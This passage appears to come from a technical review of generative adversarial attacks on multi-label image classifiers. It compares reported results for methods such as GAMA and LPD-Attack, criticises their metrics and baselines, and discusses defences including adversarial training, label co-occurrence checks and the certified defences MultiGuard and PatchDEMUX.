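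Success falls with larger target sets partly because every target has to disappear at once. If five labels each disappeared independently from 34.6% of pictures, all five would disappear from only 0.5%. The measured rate is 5.4%, so the labels tend to disappear together. CMLU-β transfers slightly better than direct optimisation on MS-COCO, but in most cases it also flips more non-target labels.

### Universal or input-conditioned?

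A universal attack is more convenient than running a generator on every picture, because the attacker doesn't need to see the pictures. With CMLU, the attacker can also choose the target labels at the last moment. The generator is also fast, but it has to be run on each picture before the picture is passed on.

Universal attacks usually need a larger perturbation than per-image attacks. Mahmood and Elhamifar's two attacks allow a rough comparison, though the experiments used different lists of labels. Their per-image attack, GMLA, removed a label from 95.1% of NUS-WIDE pictures against ML-Decoder with a fifth of the perturbation budget of CMLU, their universal attack. GMLA flipped 1.1% of the other labels, while directly optimised universal patterns flipped 2.9%. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues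 (2025) suggest optimising the pattern against changing pairs of models and data instead of one frozen classifier and a fixed training set, which could also improve the weak transfer shown in the table above.

A universal pattern is also the same whatever the picture shows. An attacker who adds the "person" pattern to everything a camera records will add it to empty streets too, and Mahmood and Elhamifar's tests don't cover which labels it changes there. An input-conditioned generator could learn to leave such pictures unchanged. Universal patterns for chosen sets of labels have also been tested only for removing labels, not adding them.

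Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds directly on a multi-label classifier. Aich and colleagues report Hamming scores for GAMA with a budget of 10 levels and no target set, while Mahmood and Elhamifar report fooling and flip rates with a budget of 12.75. These results can't be converted into each other. Poursaeed and colleagues trained both kinds in one framework, but not against multi-label classifiers.

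GAMA takes an image but no target set, and the multi-label NAG takes a target set but no image. An obvious missing attack is a generator that takes both, which could be trained on random target sets with the same losses as CMLU-β. Comparing it with CMLU-β at the same budget would show how much the image input helps, and whether NAG's weaker results come from using a generator or from training it on one label at a time.

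## How far the reported results can be compared, and how the attacks fare against defences

Aich and colleagues tested LPD-Attack and GAMA with the same datasets, surrogates, score and perturbation budget. The results are still not easy to compare, because the two papers' results for some of the older attacks differ by almost 40 points. Both papers also rely on a single score, and very different outputs can have the same score.

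### What one score leaves out

The Hamming score falls when an attack removes a true label and also when it adds a false one. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, use two measures that separate these effects. Precision is the share of reported labels that are right, and recall is the share of true labels that the classifier reports. For the picture of a person and a bicycle, they give:

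| Output after the attack | Hamming score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| {person} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {person, bicycle, car, dog} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| {car, dog} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With VGG19 as the surrogate, GAMA lowers VGG16's score on Pascal VOC to about 6%. The score could be this low because VGG16 predicts almost no objects, or because it predicts objects that aren't there.

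The score also depends on the threshold. In the earlier top-k example, an attack lowered "person" and "bicycle" to 0.45 and 0.40, so a classifier with the usual threshold returned no labels. The owner could undo this attack by lowering the threshold to 0.35. The classifier would then return exactly the two true labels, and its score would rise from 0 to 1.

Mean average precision does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under each label's precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, averaged over the labels. But it depends only on how the classifier ranks the images for each label. An attack that lowered the "person" logit by 5 in every image would leave that ranking and the average precision unchanged, although the classifier would now miss most people at a threshold of 0.5. A paper would therefore need to report both mean average precision and a measure taken at a fixed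 threshold.

Clean accuracy also affects comparisons between datasets. With VGG19 as the surrogate, GAMA lowers the mean score from 82.69% to 32.73% on VOC and from 66.64% to 18.54% on MS-COCO. The drop is slightly larger on VOC (50.0 points compared with 48.1). But 40% of the original score remains on VOC and only 28% on MS-COCO, so the attack is clearly stronger on MS-COCO in relative terms.

Jeong and colleagues criticise generator papers for reporting only one measure, and give four for single-label victims: accuracy, the share of correct predictions that the attack breaks, the share of all predictions that it changes, and the accidental correction rate. Having several measures also makes errors easier to spot. In their table, GAMA breaks 45.4% of correct predictions on bird pictures but changes only 9.5% of all predictions, which is impossible when the clean accuracy is 87%. The table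 evidently swaps the 9.5% with the 49.7% listed in the next column as the accidental correction rate.

Averages can also obscure what a score measures. Aich and colleagues report that LPD-Attack beats TAP by about 10% after training on VOC, scoring 55.88% to TAP's 65.08% (lower is better). Each figure is the mean of three multi-label Hamming scores and three single-label accuracies, and the Hamming scores account for only about 0.5 points of the 9.2-point difference.

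A fuller report on an attack against all labels would give the average number of true labels removed and false labels added per picture, the mean average precision, and the scores of the unattacked classifier. For an attack on a target set of labels, it would count removals and additions outside the set separately. It would also include a measure of visual similarity such as SSIM, because two attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ a lot in how visible they are.

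### The same baselines in two papers

The reported results disagree most clearly on GAP. Its generator is trained on VOC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and the victim is an ImageNet VGG16 with a clean accuracy of 70.15%. GAP lowers that accuracy only to 69.19% in the LPD-Attack paper, but to 34.04% in the GAMA paper. LPD-Attack itself lowers it to 32.24%, which is 36.95 percentage points below the first GAP figure but only 1.80 below the second.

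The next table extends the comparison to the average over the same six ImageNet victims. The surrogate is ResNet-152 for VOC training and DenseNet-169 for MS-COCO training. The clean average is 73.83%.

| Attack | VOC training: LPD-Attack paper | VOC training: GAMA paper | COCO training: LPD-Attack paper | COCO training: GAMA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 73.05 | 50.08 | 73.25 | 38.62 |
| CDA | 72.33 | 42.17 | 71.94 | 47.33 |
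| TAP | 69.91 | 43.58 | 42.37 | 29.52 |
| BIA | – | 36.40 | – | 31.97 |
| LPD-Attack | 45.12 | – | 27.51 | – |
| GAMA | – | 22.44 | – | 12.04 |

If the baselines in the GAMA paper are the better ones, LPD-Attack loses its lead after VOC training, since CDA and TAP are both slightly stronger. After MS-COCO training, it still beats TAP, but by 2 points instead of 15. GAMA's 23-point lead over LPD-Attack after VOC training is also unreliable, because GAP's results differ by just as much between the papers even though its method didn't change.

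The GAMA paper's baselines are stronger than the LPD-Attack paper's in some settings and weaker in others. With ResNet-152 as both surrogate and victim on VOC, GAP is weaker in the GAMA paper, where it leaves a Hamming score of 72.26%, compared with 58.78% in the LPD-Attack paper. With VGG19 in both roles, GAP is stronger in the GAMA paper, leaving 16.60% compared with 45.60%. The discrepancy therefore can't be explained by something that weakened every attack in one of the papers.

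Some explanations for the difference in results look unlikely. The victim networks are almost certainly the same, because the unattacked classifiers' scores in the two papers match to within about 0.01 points. Random variation between training runs is also too small to explain the difference, at least judging by GAMA's five runs, whose averages differed by less than three points. On VOC the number of weight updates is the same, because Aich and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with 32 pictures per batch in the LPD-Attack paper and for 10 epochs with 16 per batch in the GAMA paper. On MS-COCO they used twice as many updates in the LPD-Attack paper and still got much weaker baselines on ImageNet.

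Several possibilities remain:

- The batch sizes differ, and so does the number of times the generator sees each picture. Either could matter even with the same number of updates.
- The clamping in the LPD-Attack experiments, which may have damaged the VOC pictures by itself, could also have weakened the training. If the pictures were still normalised at that point, the clamped pixels would pass no gradient back to the generator, and it might learn very little. The ImageNet tests would then show only the weak perturbation if they left the clamping out. This would explain much of the pattern, but it is a guess about code that the paper doesn't describe in enough detail.
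- The two groups of experiments may have used different layers for TAP, or different versions of the generator for the older attacks. A different layer could not explain the results for GAP and CDA, which don't use one.

Neither paper settles the matter. An easy check would be to run unattacked images through each test program, including the clamping step, and see whether the scores stay at their clean values.

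### What a fair comparison needs

Unfair baselines are a problem for single-label attacks as well. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark, reviews more than 100 transfer attacks and tests them under the same settings, with a perturbation budget of 16 and 1,000 images. Several newer methods are weaker than an older one. For example, VMI-FGSM, a per-image attack, succeeds 52.7% of the time on average, while two later attacks of the same type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reach 36.3% and 39.9%.

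The benchmark recommends comparing attacks with others of the same type, using up-to-date weights for the victim models, saving perturbed pictures as ordinary image files before testing them, and reporting how much computation the attacks use. Up-to-date weights matter because newer versions of the standard ResNets were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool. Jeong and colleagues (2026) probably used the same weights as the 2022 GAMA paper, since their ResNet-50 has the same clean accuracy, 74.60%, and three other victim models match to within 0.01 points.

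Attacks of the same type are harder to compare on multi-label classifiers because two generators may have different goals. A fair test would also have to fix the threshold and the target sets. It would help if each new paper first reproduced one published baseline with its original settings. Doing so would have exposed the disagreement over GAP.

The number of test images limits how precisely attacks can be compared. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the benchmark can't distinguish attacks that differ by a point or two. Jeong and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on the whole ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images.

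### Mostly convolutional victims

GAMA's six multi-label victim models are two VGGs, two ResNets and two DenseNets, and LPD-Attack's three come from the same families. Mahmood and Elhamifar also test their universal attacks on ASL and ML-Decoder. Transferring an attack from a DenseNet-169 surrogate to DenseNet-121 is much easier than the term "black-box" may suggest.

In the benchmark, the victim's architecture can greatly affect an attack's success rate. The following rates are for single-label ImageNet victims. The DSVA attack trains its generator on features from self-supervised transformers.

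| Victim | CDA | TAP | DSVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 99.2% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 95.9% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| ViT (transformer) | 38.3% | 53.5% | 56.3% |
| PiT (transformer) | 44.6% | 69.7% | 36.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 68.7% | 94.1% | 53.1% |
| Visformer (mixes convolution and attention) | 91.6% | 98.4% | 66.1% |

TAP almost always fools the convolutional networks but fools the plain vision transformer (ViT) only about half the time, even with a perturbation budget of 16. DSVA, which uses transformer features in training, is only slightly better than TAP on ViT and much worse on the other three models.

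Jeong and colleagues tested GAMA with and without their addition, SCGA, on transformers and on two other recent types of network, mixers and Mamba models. They note that transformers tend to show smaller changes and suggest that transformer features are arranged differently from those of the convolutional surrogate. All these victim models are single-label classifiers.

GAMA's tests on object detectors come closer to testing a multi-label transformer. After training on VOC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAMA cuts the mean average precision of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 60.7% to 8.0%, and that of the convolutional Faster R-CNN from 58.2% to 17.2%. But DETR normally passes the image through a ResNet before the transformer, so the attack may work mainly by disrupting the ResNet.

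The missing test of generative attacks on a multi-label transformer would not be difficult to run. Jacob and colleagues use a multi-label vision transformer with public weights, which reaches an average precision of 91.1% on MS-COCO. An attacker could run the existing GAMA and LPD-Attack generators against it without retraining. Van Thiel has attacked a transformer-based multi-label classifier, but with per-image attacks that use that classifier's gradients.

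There is even less evidence for vision-language models. Aich and colleagues ran CLIP on some of GAMA's perturbed VOC images, and the two best-fitting labels differed from those for the clean images. They show examples but give no success rate. CLIP is also an odd choice for testing transfer, because GAMA is trained using CLIP's vectors. The benchmark's review covers attacks on models that answer questions about images, but its measurements are all for image classifiers.

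### Blurring, purifying and adversarial training

Aich and colleagues tested GAMA against two defences that clean up a picture before it reaches the classifier. A median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of the 3 by 3 square around it, which removes fine noise. NRP (neural representation purifier) is a separate network trained to remove adversarial perturbations.

The table gives the mean accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers (VGG16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121). The generators were trained on VOC with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. The figures without a defence are averages of the paper's separate results for the same three classifiers.

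| Attack | No defence | Median blur | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 70.1% | 62.4% |
| GAP | 57.1% | 58.4% | 45.8% |
| CDA | 51.0% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| TAP | 41.9% | 38.8% | 37.7% |
| BIA | 39.4% | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| GAMA | 28.7% | 37.0% | 26.1% |

GAMA leaves the lowest average accuracy in both cases, and Aich and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust attack. But under the blur, its lead over BIA shrinks from 10.6 points to 1.5, and TAP and BIA are both stronger than GAMA on ResNet-152.

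The defences work surprisingly badly. NRP lowers accuracy in every row, even during an attack. The blur helps noticeably only against GAMA. It lowers accuracy under CDA, TAP and BIA, perhaps because it removes useful detail but leaves most of the perturbation's larger patterns.

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images to make it resist them, is much more effective. Aich and colleagues plot the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained this way, without an attack and under all five attacks, and every value falls between about 44.5% and 45.5%. GAMA lowers accuracy slightly more than the other attacks, but a difference of a fraction of a point has no practical value. The same GAMA generator cuts the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 74.6% to 28.0%. However, adversarial training also reduces accuracy without an attack by almost 30 points, from 74.6% to about 45%.

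Jeong and colleagues found something similar for BIA, which lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained transformer from 48.8% to 45.6% and that of an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, from 58.4% to 53.9%. Adding SCGA to BIA lowered accuracy by only another 0.3 points on each. Simple image processing gave uneven protection. The classifier kept 63.5% accuracy with JPEG compression, 47.8% with fewer colour levels, and 44.8% with random resizing and padding.

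The benchmark includes five defences. I-FGSM in the next table is a simple per-image attack that transfers poorly. The benchmark counts any wrong prediction as a success, even if the classifier was already wrong before the attack, so the I-FGSM result roughly indicates how many errors each defended classifier makes when the attack is weak.

| Defence | I-FGSM | CDA | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
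| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% |
| DiffPure (purifies with a diffusion model) | 8.7% | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| HGD (a denoising network) | 5.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% |

TAP's 41% success rate against adversarial training is less than two points above the weak attack's. HGD is the best defence against I-FGSM (first column) but is useless against both generators, so a defender who tested only against I-FGSM would have chosen the worst defence.

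None of these results is for a multi-label victim model. Adversarial training could work differently on such a model, because it has to resist changes to every label at once, and the loss of clean accuracy could be larger or smaller. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defences. An attacker who expected a median blur could train the generator with one between it and the surrogate, so that it learned perturbations that still work after blurring.

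### Checking whether the labels belong together

Multi-label classifiers, unlike single-label ones, can be defended by checking whether the reported labels make sense together. In *GAMA*, Aich and colleagues do this with the same co-occurrence matrix that filters the attack's texts. If a perturbed picture makes the classifier report "sofa" and "train", which never appear together in the training pictures, the check detects the attack.

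To measure how well an attack avoids detection, they perturb all the test pictures and build a second matrix from the classifier's answers. The precision p is the share of pairs in this second matrix that also occur in the original one. If m is the misclassification rate (one minus the accuracy), the context score is their harmonic mean:

context score = 2pm / (p + m)

An attack gets a high context score only if it causes many errors and the resulting label pairs are plausible. GAMA has the highest context score on both VOC and MS-COCO, averaged over white-box attacks with each surrogate. Aich and colleagues call it the best undetected attack.

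The context score doesn't measure how often the check would catch an attack, though. Suppose one attack has p = 0.95 and m = 0.50, and another has p = 0.80 and m = 0.80. The first scores 0.66 and the second 0.80, although the second produces four times the share of impossible pairs. GAMA could therefore outscore other attacks by causing more errors, without being harder to detect.

The matrix also records only whether a pair ever occurs. If an attack made the classifier add "sofa" and "train" to every picture, the check would catch it every time, but the matrix would gain only a few impossible pairs. The share of attacked pictures that pass the check would be a better measure. Mahmood and Elhamifar's consistent fooling rate works this way, but uses a hierarchy of labels instead of the matrix.

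The check can detect attacks that replace or add labels, but not attacks that only remove them from a plausible output. If every pair of labels in the original output is plausible, the pairs left after the removal are plausible too. An empty output always passes because it contains no pairs.

### Certified defences

An attacker who knows about a defence can often get around it. A certified defence, however, comes with a proof that no attack of a given kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. Two such defences exist for multi-label classifiers, and they cover different kinds of attack.

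In *MultiGuard* (2022), Jinyuan Jia, Wenjie Qu and Neil Gong introduced the first one. It extends randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier and scales to large networks:

1. Add random noise to the picture many times.
2. Run the classifier on every noisy copy and record how often it reports each label. This estimates the label's probability.
3. Report the k labels with the highest probabilities.

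A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the label probabilities only by a limited amount. MultiGuard uses this to calculate the minimum number of true labels guaranteed to remain among the k reported ones under any perturbation below a given Euclidean size. For a picture with three true labels, the guarantee might be that at least two remain. Earlier proofs assume a classifier that outputs a single label, and give weaker guarantees when extended to several.

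The perturbations that randomized smoothing can guarantee against are far smaller than those made by generator attacks. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a picture by 10 levels has a Euclidean size of (10/255) × √150,528, or about 15, on a scale from 0 to 1. In standard single-label smoothing, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 protects against perturbations only up to a size of about 1.5, even if the classifier is right on 99.9% of the noisy copies. Reaching 15 in the same way would take noise with a standard deviation of about 5, which is five times the full range of pixel values and would hide the picture.

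Smoothing may still help where the proof doesn't apply. In the benchmark, TAP's success rate against the smoothed ImageNet classifier was only about three percentage points higher than that of the weak I-FGSM attack.

PatchDEMUX defends against attackers who can change only one small region of the picture, but in any way they like, for example with a printed sticker. Jacob and colleagues treat a multi-label classifier as a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label, and protect each with an existing single-label defence. Their experiments use PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the picture with masks so that at least one mask hides the patch completely. For each picture, PatchDEMUX counts the labels whose answers no patch can change and assumes that the attacker can make every other answer wrong. This gives a guaranteed minimum for precision and recall.

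That assumption is too pessimistic if there is only one patch. In one of their examples, a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and an attacker could hide any of the three. But hiding the dog or the bicycle requires a patch in the bottom left corner, and hiding the people requires one near the top. One patch can't be in both places, so the classifier will still detect at least one of the three labels, which raises the guaranteed recall from 0 to 1/3.

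The table gives average precision for a vision transformer and a patch that covers about 2% of the picture. The last column uses the improved calculation for a single patch.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | PatchDEMUX, no attack | PatchDEMUX, guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| Pascal VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

The defence reduces performance on clean pictures only slightly, but the average precision it guarantees against patches is much lower. Many objects in MS-COCO are small, so a mask can hide the object along with the patch. For patches that cover 32% of the picture, the guaranteed average precision falls almost to zero.

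Jacob and colleagues write that testing existing multi-label attacks "is not necessary", and cite GAMA and LPD-Attack among them. This is correct for attacks confined to a patch, because the guarantee already covers the worst case. But GAMA and LPD-Attack change pixels across the whole image, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and masking one region would leave the rest of the perturbation in place. The guarantee would apply to a generator trained to fill a small patch.

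Nobody seems to have tested a generator attack against either defence. MultiGuard is the more promising to test because smoothing held up well on ImageNet, and the existing GAMA generators would do for a first test. A stronger test would train a new generator with MultiGuard's random noise added to the surrogate's input, so that the attack is adapted to the defence.
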